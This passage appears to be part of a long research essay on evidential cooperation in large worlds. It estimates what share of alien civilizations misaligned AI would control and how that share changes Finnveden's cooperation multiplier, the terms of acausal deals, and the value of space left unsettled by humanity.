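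Anyone who acts only after learning how Earth turned out also needs the whole distribution. If humanity plans to spend part of its distant resources on the values of misaligned AIs elsewhere, it will have those resources only if Earth succeeds. In Case B, Earth's success means that misaligned AI runs about 2% of other civilizations, not 50%, so there are few such AIs to cooperate with. Matolcsi's hope concerns worlds where Earth has failed, and in Case B those worlds have very few successful civilizations to offer a reward.

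Ratios inferred from an average share can also be wrong. Finnveden assumes that civilizations under misaligned AI don't greatly outnumber those with evolved values. This holds in Case A, where the two are equally numerous. In Case B the average share is also 50%, but there's a 50% chance that misaligned civilizations are 99 times as numerous.

### Soares's one-third

So far we have treated other civilizations as similar to Earth, but Soares does not. He is very pessimistic about humanity, yet in 2022 he guessed that only a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI.

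He says he doesn't have much of an argument for this. The problem strikes him as "hard but not that hard", and he suspects that quite a few species are cleverer than humans when they reach our level of technology, or think more coherently, or cooperate better. A hive mind, for instance, wouldn't have rival companies trying to finish first, so it could take its time. He thinks a species has several ways to end up better placed than we are, since any one of these advantages might be enough and every species has a strong interest in getting this right.

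The guess feeds into the odds he gave for a humanity that never builds superintelligence. He begins with odds of four to one that somebody stronger eventually overpowers such a humanity, which makes 80% and 20%. If a third of advanced species have lost control to their AI, the 80% divides into about 53% for evolved aliens and 27% for misaligned AI. Rounding to the nearest ten gives his 50% for evolved aliens, 30% for misaligned alien AI and 20% for humans keeping control. (The rounding raises the misaligned share of the conquerors from 33% to 37.5%, which is well within the error of a wild guess.)

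The four-to-one odds depend on there being aliens to meet. Soares expects them because humanity seems to have arrived early. If intelligent life were common, expansionist species would soon occupy most of the space, and new species could appear only before that happened. If it were extremely rare, it could appear at almost any point in the universe's habitable history. He thinks life on Earth appeared within perhaps a billion years of the earliest possible date, with ten billion as a weak upper limit. He regards this early arrival as weak to moderate evidence that life is common.

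The division also assumes that a species' misaligned AI is as likely to reach us as a species that kept control of its AI. Either could be more likely. An AI that destroys its makers and itself, as in The Conversation's war, never conquers anyone. But an AI that cares only about expansion might set out sooner than a species that stops to debate what it wants. So one-third of species could make up more or less than one-third of the powers humanity would meet, and a different share of the galaxies those powers own.

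Soares's opinions, taken together, give a different answer for each group of civilizations that we might compare with Earth.

| Group of civilizations | What Soares expects |
|---|---|
| Branches of Earth that separate shortly before a takeover | Almost all fail if Earth fails |
| Branches that separated fifty or more years ago | More successes, because different people are born |
| Civilizations that look about as competent as ours | A decent chance that they nearly all fail if Earth fails |
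| All technologically advanced species | About a third destroy themselves with misaligned AI |

These are broadly compatible, but they show that "civilizations like ours" can mean groups with very different success rates. Someone interested in ECL has to choose the group that matches the agents they hope to cooperate with. If those are all the agents in a large universe, the matching group is presumably the one in the bottom row.

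### How unusual Earth would have to be

If a third of advanced species lose control, the odds of takeover for a species picked at random are 1 to 2. Greenblatt's 85% for Soares's view of Earth means odds of 17 to 3, which are about 11 times higher. To justify that difference, whatever Soares knows about Earth in particular would have to be about 11 times as common among species that fail as among species that succeed.

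That condition is demanding because it requires that at most about 9% of the species that succeed look like Earth at this stage, even if every species that fails does. Soares does think Earth looks bad, and describes the world as rushing ahead without serious thought about how to get good outcomes from very capable AI. But it's hard to know how unusual that is, since any species with more than one powerful group could end up in a race, and software is easy to copy on any planet. If even a quarter of the successful species went through a similarly reckless period, recklessness could multiply the odds of failure by no more than four, which would raise a probability of one-third to two-thirds.

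The timing of human technology is another reason to doubt that most species would be much more capable than we are. Humans started building cities and machines more or less as soon as they were able to, instead of first evolving for another million years. If that is typical, other species also reach advanced technology with minds only just good enough to invent it. A hive mind or an unusually patient species could be an exception, but Soares would be right only if there were many such exceptions.

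*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* uses the name "Civ-Similarity Hypothesis" for a view at least close to the idea that Earth isn't special. Under this hypothesis, a space-faring civilization descended from humans would produce about as much utility as other space-faring civilizations do. If that is true, and if aliens would use most of the resources that humanity left unused, preventing extinction matters less for the universe as a whole, and it matters more that any human space-faring civilization has aligned AI.

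Supporters of the hypothesis appeal to mediocrity, the principle that we should assume our own case is ordinary unless we have strong evidence otherwise. They add that every space-faring civilization has to survive similar dangers and win similar contests for power, which should leave the survivors more alike than the species they came from. One reader found the hypothesis implausible because people have at least some control over what humans do and none over what aliens do. The reply was that the hypothesis is about how much good each civilization can be expected to produce, not how much more anyone could add by trying. That is a fair answer, but it also shows how little the hypothesis settles, since two civilizations can have the same expected value even if one turns out wonderfully and the other fills its galaxies with nothing of interest. Mediocrity is a reason to think that other planets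 have odds like ours, which fixes the average of θ but not its spread.

The appeal to mediocrity also relies on a very small sample. *Is the Deutsch-Wallace theorem redundant?*, a paper on probability in quantum mechanics, sets out the standard way to learn an unknown chance from repeated trials. You start with a credence in each possible value of the chance, and multiply it by how likely that value made the results you saw. With *M* successes in *N* trials, the credence in a value *x* becomes proportional to

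(earlier credence in *x*) × *x*ᴹ × (1 − *x*)ᴺ⁻ᴹ

When *N* is large, nearly all of the credence ends up close to *M*/*N*, whatever you believed at the start, unless you had ruled that value out. If astronomers learned the results of a hundred AI transitions and thirty had gone well, someone who began by treating every success rate as equally likely would be 90% sure that the true rate was between about 23% and 38%.

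With a single failure, the same person would have an average estimate of 33% and a 90% range from about 3% to 78%, which is too wide to be very informative. *N* is still 0 because Earth's transition hasn't finished, so for now the formula returns whatever opinion you put in.

Looking at the sky doesn't help much either. Soares expects expansionist civilizations to spread at a large fraction of the speed of light, so they would arrive soon after their light does. We could see them coming for maybe a few million years, which is brief on a cosmic timescale. We should therefore expect an empty sky whether or not most of them are aligned.

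Treating Earth as typical still seems a better starting point than treating it as unusually bad or unusually good, and a model that assumes equal difficulty everywhere at least makes that assumption easy to see. But the answer has to include the uncertainty about how typical we are. For someone who gives takeover on Earth a 35% chance, the average share for other civilizations is 21% if the local evidence has doubled the odds and 52% if it has halved them. With a factor of eleven, like the one Soares's numbers imply, the share could be as low as 5% if Earth is unlucky or as high as 86% if it is lucky.

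## Calculations that use a share of misaligned civilizations

People who want to act on ECL have to estimate what share of other civilizations is misaligned, even with little evidence. In 2023, Finnveden published a calculation of how much ECL should raise the value of helping distant civilizations in general, compared with promoting only our own values. The help would come through AI. For instance, developers could try to keep spite out of an AI's values so that, if it turns out misaligned, it still treats the aliens it meets decently.

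In the model, we can either benefit our own values by *x* units or give one unit of benefit to a civilization picked at random. The overlap between a civilization's values and ours ranges from 0, if we don't care whether it gets what it wants, to 1, if we care about that as much as about getting what we want. If the average overlap is *f*, the unit we give away is worth *f* to us on average, so we should benefit our own values only if *x* is larger than *f*.

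ECL changes the comparison because our choice is evidence about what others choose. Finnveden calls the strength of this evidence our influence on a civilization, meaning how much more likely it is to take the equivalent option if we take ours. The universe is so large that what we do ourselves hardly matters next to what our choice indicates about everyone else. The two options are then worth:

- Helping our own values: *x* × (influence on each civilization, weighted by its overlap with us, added up). Other civilizations would be helping themselves, which benefits us only as far as their values resemble ours.
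- Helping at random: *f* × (influence on each civilization, added up).

Dividing the second sum by the first gives the factor by which ECL raises the value of helping strangers. Write *a* for our average influence on civilizations that share our values and *b* for our average influence on those that don't, with partial overlap counting partly towards each. The factor becomes

1 + ((1 − f) / f) × (b / a)

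Finnveden then guesses that there is a one-third chance our values turn out to be simple, such as wanting more pleasure, in which case perhaps a third of evolved civilizations share them. In the other two-thirds of cases, our values are complicated products of human history, and about 10% do. The weighted average gives an *f* of about 18%. For *b*/*a*, Finnveden feels "pretty clueless" and picks one-third. The factor is then 1 + (0.82 / 0.18) × (1/3), or about 2.5.

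ECL raises the value to us of one unit of benefit to a random civilization from 18% of a unit to about 45%. Someone who could instead benefit their own values by 0.3 units should do so if they ignore ECL, but should help the other civilization if they take ECL into account.

The average combines a factor of 1.7 for someone sure of having simple values with a factor of 4 for someone sure of having complicated ones. The factor is lower for simple values because a person who already cares about aliens gains less from a new reason to do so.

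"Obviously those numbers were terrible," Finnveden writes, and expects that more thought would lead to a factor between 1.5 and 10. With the overlap *f* at 18%, the factor is only 5.6 even if we have as much influence on civilizations that disagree with us as on those that agree. With equal influence, it reaches 10 if *f* is 10%. A factor of 1.5 requires a *b*/*a* of about 0.11 when *f* is 18%. That is close to a guess Finnveden makes about humans, that one person's decision is at least 10% as much evidence about the decisions of people with different values as about those of people who share them.

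It could be less than that for aliens. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. If *b*/*a* is close to zero, the factor is close to 1 and ECL barely changes what anyone should do.

Finnveden cites an argument that we should act as if our choices are linked to those of many agents who are not exact copies of us, because much more is at stake if such links exist. One reader made a related complaint that these agents may still want the same things as we do, so the argument gives us no particular reason to help anyone who wants something else.

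### Whether misaligned AIs at most double the result

The factor of 2.5 does not depend on the share of civilizations that are misaligned. It would be the same if misaligned AI ran 99 civilizations out of 100. Finnveden initially assumes that our choices give no evidence about what misaligned AIs do, so our influence on them is zero and they add nothing to either sum. The same goes for civilizations that care only about their own surroundings.

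But the value that ECL multiplies would be much lower, because a gift to a random civilization might go to a misaligned AI whose values may mean nothing to us. If half of the recipients are like that, the gift's value falls from 18% to 9% of a unit before accounting for ECL, and from 45% to about 23% after. Finnveden deliberately leaves out the value before ECL and asks only how much ECL adds to it.

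Finnveden then allows for some influence on misaligned AIs. This group is about as large as the civilizations with evolved values, or at least not significantly larger, and there is less reason to cooperate with it, so including it "won't more than double" the value of helping strangers.

We can write this as a formula. If there are *r* misaligned civilizations for each one with evolved values, and our influence on them is *q* times our average influence on the evolved ones, including them multiplies the result by

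1 + r × q

as long as their values don't overlap with ours. (If they do overlap, the increase is smaller.) With equal numbers and equal influence, the result exactly doubles.

The published breakdowns for Earth can't be used to determine *r*, but they show how much the formula depends on it. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* gives a 22% probability of AI takeover and a further 9% probability of extinction without takeover. Only futures that leave somebody in charge are relevant, so removing the extinctions leaves 22 parts misaligned to 69 parts other. In this calculation, the 69 parts can include tyrannies, because a tyrant's values also come from an evolved species.

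Critch's figures in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* can give a much higher ratio. He assigns 35% to loss of control and 50% to slow industrial extinction. If machines outlast humanity in both cases, the ratio of misaligned to other outcomes is 85 to 15. The machines in the slower case may be obedient, however, and counting them as aligned changes the ratio to 35 to 65.

Counting them as misaligned seems closer to Finnveden's definition, because few people would have wanted to be replaced, and once those few have also died, it isn't obvious whom the machines are obeying.

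| Split among futures that leave a successor | Misaligned per evolved (*r*) | Increase with equal influence | Increase with a third of the influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: 22 to 69 | 0.32 | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| Critch, obedient machines count as aligned: 35 to 65 | 0.54 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Critch, all machines count as misaligned: 85 to 15 | 5.7 | 6.7 times | 2.9 times |

Soares's guess that a third of advanced species lose control would give an *r* of 0.5, close to the middle row. In the bottom row, assuming equal influence on misaligned AIs and evolved civilizations raises the original 2.5 to about 17. The figure less than doubles only if our influence on a misaligned AI is less than about 18% of our influence on an evolved civilization. Our influence may well be that weak, given how different the minds and situations are, but then only weak correlation would limit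 the increase, not the numbers of civilizations.

Finnveden's second reason is a better defence of the limit. It compares misaligned AIs with evolved civilizations that haven't yet built such powerful AI. Every civilization that ends up under misaligned AI was once at that stage. Its people could have considered, as we can, whether to make their AI kinder to strangers in case they lost control of it, and our choice is evidence about theirs.

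If we count all of those people, and each civilization produces at most one misaligned AI, then misaligned AIs cannot outnumber evolved decision-makers. Even on the most pessimistic reading of Critch, there would be 85 misaligned AIs for every 100 civilizations that once had to make the choice. Including the AIs would then multiply the result by at most 1.85, and no split of probability among the outcomes could raise that multiplier above 2.

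This defence works for anything a civilization can do before it loses control, including the interventions Finnveden has in mind. It doesn't work for promises about how to use the stars, because a civilization that loses control will never own any. Only civilizations that keep control count for those promises, so the ratio in the table matters again.

Both versions assume that every civilization is either an evolved species or an AI that such a species built. Finnveden finds this division fairly natural, since evolution has to produce intelligent creatures before they can design others. But if most of the benefit from a better-behaved AI went to some other kind of being, the calculation would leave most of it out.

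### The price of a deal

Finnveden's multiplier applies to help given to civilizations in general. A deal between two particular groups depends differently on their relative numbers. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden imagines a universe with many AIs that want only paperclips and many that want only staples. Each paperclip AI can give up one paperclip to make six staples, while each staple AI can give up one staple to make one paperclip.

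An AI of either kind that follows the deal makes it 20 percentage points more likely that another of its own kind does the same, and 10 points more likely that one of the other kind does. These figures are each AI's estimate of its influence, since none of them can communicate. A deal that benefits both sides exists if the gains from trade outweigh the weaker influence across groups:

6 × (10 / 20) × (10 / 20) = 1.5

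This is more than 1, so they can make a deal. The number of AIs on each side cancels out of the formula. If one group is much larger, each of its members can contribute less.

The number of paperclips each staple AI has to make depends on the relative sizes of the two groups. If the groups are equal, it has to make between two and three for every paperclip that a paperclip AI gives up. If there are 85 staple AIs for every 15 paperclip AIs, it has to make only between 0.35 and 0.53. If there are 22 staple AIs for every 69 paperclip AIs, it has to make between 6.3 and 9.4. So the split can change the terms of a deal without affecting whether one is possible.

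That is only true if both sides agree about the numbers. Finnveden notes that each side could reasonably treat its own existence as evidence that its kind is common. If each kind thinks it is twice as numerous as the other, the paperclip AIs will want at least four paperclips from each staple AI, and the staple AIs will offer at most 1.5. In this example, the deal fails whenever both sides overestimate their own numbers so much that their estimates of the ratio differ by a factor of more than 1.5. Human researchers already disagree by more than that, since Christiano's split and the more pessimistic reading of Critch's differ by a factor of nearly 18. Superintelligent AIs would presumably have better estimates, but humans who want to start cooperating now have to rely on estimates like these.

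### One success rate for every civilization

Another model compares work on alignment with work on cooperative AI, which would look for deals that benefit several value systems. This model depends on the share of civilizations that succeed at alignment, which it calculates by assuming that each civilization is as likely to succeed as we are.

The modeller begins with a guess for *F*, the share of all advanced AIs that have our values. But people make the decisions that ECL is about, so the model also needs *c*, the share of civilizations whose people have our values. If *p* is the probability that a civilization aligns its AI, AIs with our values can arise in two ways:

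- A civilization with our values succeeds at alignment. This accounts for *c* × *p* of all AIs.
- A civilization with other values fails, and its AI ends up with our values by luck. The model sets the probability of this luck at *F*, on the assumption that failed AIs have our values as often as AIs in general do. This accounts for (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*) × *F*.

These two shares have to add up to *F*. Solving for *c* gives

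c = F × p / (p − (1 − p) × F)

Suppose 5% of AIs have our values by chance. The table shows the share of civilizations with our values at four success rates. The first rate, 78%, is the highest consistent with Christiano's 22% probability of takeover. The last column sets the 5% to zero, so a failed AI never has our values. The modeller mentions this possibility for people who think evolution can produce our values but training almost never would.

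| Chance that a civilization aligns its AI | Civilizations with our values, if failures can match them by luck | The same, without luck |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 6.3% | 25% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% |

If misaligned AIs can end up with our values by luck, the success rate hardly matters until it gets low. If they can't, every AI with our values has to come from a civilization that shares those values and succeeds at alignment. At a success rate of 20%, that takes an average of five civilizations with our values for each such AI. The difference between 6.3% and 25% comes from an assumption about where misaligned AIs get their values, with the odds of misalignment held fixed.

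When *p* is less than *F*, the model gives no sensible answer. At a success rate of 4%, the formula with luck gives −25% as the share of civilizations with our values. Even if every civilization had our values, only 4% would build an AI that kept them, so the share of AIs with our values couldn't reach 5%. A researcher who gives alignment a 5% chance in every civilization therefore can't use this model with a guess that 10% of AIs share our values. The researcher has to lower the guess or allow some civilizations to be better at alignment than others.

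The split has a more direct effect on the final results, because making misaligned AI more cooperative only helps where AI is misaligned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that our working on this makes people who share our values 30 percentage points more likely to do the same, and people who don't 10 points more likely. Lowering the alignment success rate from 78% to 20% then makes the benefit about 3.7 times as large. Nearly all of the increase comes from the share of AIs that are misaligned, which grows about 3.6 times, from 22% to 80%. The small remainder comes from the change in *c*.

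The model also subtracts for the work that each choice displaces. If we choose to work on cooperation, similar people elsewhere are probably doing so too, which leaves them less time for alignment. The modeller compares three kinds of work, and for each unit of evidence in favour of one kind, subtracts half a unit from each of the other two. Without some such correction, the calculation could count the same effort twice, because a starting guess about how many AIs share our values already accounts for other civilizations trying to align theirs.

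Adding a small amount of influence on other civilizations changed the results less than the modeller had expected, but in many cases it still determined which kind of work came out ahead. The modeller found that strong opinions about some inputs could change the conclusions drastically, but that with reasonable uncertainty about them, work on cooperation was competitive with work on alignment.

### Counting civilizations, resources or partners

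The calculations so far count each civilization once, regardless of how much it controls. Finnveden says the importance of acting for a set of values depends on the "power-weighted" number of actors who hold them, multiplied by how much we correlate with those actors on average. If the power-weighted number is ten times as high for one set of values as for another, but the actors who hold the first set correlate with us half as much, the first set gets five times the weight.

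The share of civilizations run by misaligned AIs can be quite different from the share of resources they control. If misaligned AIs run three in ten civilizations, and each of these controls three times as much as each of the others, then misaligned AIs control 9/16 of the resources, or about 56%.

The same choice arises when we don't know how crowded the universe is. *Decision-Relevance of worlds and ADT implementations* considers somebody who thinks of their decision as settling what all their exact copies do. Such a person should care more about possible universes where the decision has more effect. They could weight each universe by how many copies of them it contains, or by how many resources the copies' descendants will control. In earlier estimates of how common spacefaring civilizations are, Finnveden in 2019 and the researcher Jay Olson in 2020 weighted universes by the number of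 copies, while Tristan Cook in 2022 weighted them by resources.

Researchers can use these weights to estimate how much of the space that humanity might have settled would go to other civilizations if humanity never settled it. Based on Cook's figures, the estimate is 90% when weighted by copies of us and 84% when weighted by resources. Crowded universes contain more copies, but each copy's descendants get less room, so weighting by resources favors crowded universes less. A more cautious estimate, based on Finnveden's figures and weighted by resources, is 64%. All three estimates require a decision theory in which our copies' choices count. Without that, the estimates fall below 50% with Cook's figures and below 1% with Finnveden's.

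The value of the space that other civilizations would take in humanity's absence depends on how much of it goes to misaligned AIs. Suppose someone values space held by evolved aliens at 45% of what it would be worth if used for that person's own values, as in Finnveden's calculation with ECL, and gives no value to space held by misaligned AIs. Suppose also that other civilizations take 84% of the space humanity leaves behind. If 24% of that space goes to misaligned AIs, as in Christiano's ratio, other civilizations make up for 84% × 76% × 45%, or about 29%, of the value lost through humanity's absence. If 85% goes to misaligned AIs, other civilizations make up for only 6%. Replacing 84% with the cautious 64% would lower these results to 22% and 4%, so the disagreement about misaligned AI matters more here than the disagreement about how crowded the universe is.

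Some scientists would object to using numbers like these at all. An astrobiologist who commented on this work doubted that anyone should move millions of dollars based on guesses about how common aliens are, because writing down an estimate doesn't make us more certain. Another commenter replied that having only an unreliable best guess is no reason to treat the effect as zero, and that the proper conclusion may be that we can't tell whether some of these interventions do good or harm. The ranges above support that conclusion better than they support ignoring aliens.

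Weighting by resources might also narrow the range of values that a cooperator has to consider. *The Convergent Path to the Stars* applies this weighting to the people who most influence what a spacefaring civilization becomes, and describes mechanisms that could make them more alike than aliens in general. If this similarity raised the average overlap with our values from 18% to a third, Finnveden's factor would drop from 2.5 to 1.7. But greater similarity among aliens wouldn't necessarily increase that overlap.

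A powerful civilization is of little use as a partner if it doesn't cooperate. Misaligned AIs may not care about anything far away, or may reject the reasoning behind ECL. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* gives several reasons why supporters of some value systems might take part more than others. They may think about cooperation more often, perhaps because their priorities conflict with everyone else's. They may also know more about what others want, and their own values may be better known.

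For disagreements among humans, Finnveden suggests dividing effort according to how many people hold each set of values and accept ECL, perhaps with an adjustment for values that are rarer on Earth than elsewhere. The equivalent adjustment for AIs could be upward or downward. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden considers the possibility that many AIs, but almost no evolved beings who haven't yet built such AI, treat their own choices as evidence about others' choices. In that case, we might have more influence on the average AI than on the average alien.

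The table applies two invented adjustments to the splits for Earth. In the first, a misaligned civilization holds three times as much as one that isn't misaligned. In the second, a tenth of misaligned civilizations and half of the others cooperate. Each figure is the share belonging to misaligned civilizations.

| Starting ratio | Of civilizations | Of resources | Of participants | Of participants' resources |
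|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: 22 to 69 | 24% | 49% | 6% | 16% |
| Critch, obedient machines count as aligned: 35 to 65 | 35% | 62% | 10% | 24% |
| Critch, all machines count as misaligned: 85 to 15 | 85% | 94% | 53% | 77% |

The misaligned share derived from a single forecast can therefore range from 6% to 49%. Which column to use depends on the question. An AI travelling through space will meet others roughly in proportion to the territory they hold, so resources are the right measure of who benefits if it treats others well. The last column is a better guide to what help it might receive in return.

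Putting these figures into Finnveden's formula can discount misaligned AIs twice, because Finnveden's measure of influence is already zero for a civilization that has no equivalent choice to make. If we have removed the civilizations that don't take part, we should use our average influence on the remaining ones, which is higher than the average for the whole group.

### Mixed outcomes

Both models sort AIs into those that have their makers' values and those that don't, so neither includes mixed outcomes. No forecaster gives mixed outcomes a separate probability, but we can set rough limits on the misaligned share by counting every category that might contain them first as aligned and then as misaligned.

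Two of Christiano's mixed outcomes could be classified differently. One is the 11% in which AI takes over and most people survive. Counting all of that as evolved values changes the ratio of misaligned to evolved values from 22:69 to 11:80, which lowers the misaligned share from 24% to 12%. The other is the 15% for lasting damage without a takeover or mass death. Counting that as misaligned instead changes the ratio from 22:69 to 37:54, which raises the misaligned share to 41%. With equal influence, including misaligned AIs in Finnveden's calculation would then multiply the result by between 1.1 and 1.7, so the limit of 2 holds however we classify the mixed cases.

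In Critch's estimate, it is unclear whether the 50% for slow extinction should count as misaligned. Counting it raises the misaligned share from 35% to 85%, a change nearly as large as the gap between a fairly ordinary estimate and the most pessimistic one.

The limits are useless if most outcomes are mixed. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example of fifty surviving AIs, each with a 10% chance of being aligned, the misaligned share is about 0.5% if we count every mixed civilization as aligned, and almost 100% if we count them all as misaligned.

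Counting resources avoids the problem. If the fifty AIs divide everything equally, misaligned AIs hold 90% of the resources on average. They also hold 90% on average if a single AI wins in each civilization, because nine in ten winners are misaligned. Civilizations with one power and civilizations with many can then be counted in the same total, without a separate mixed category. The 90% figure would change if aligned AIs were better or worse than misaligned AIs at keeping their share.

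By the same measure, the solar-system utopia is misaligned to many decimal places, however happy its people are.

The fifty AIs and the single winner still differ for someone looking for partners. With fifty AIs, nearly every civilization contains a few that share their makers' values, and together these hold about a tenth of its resources. With a single winner, nine civilizations in ten contain no such partner, and in the remaining one, an AI with its makers' values controls everything.
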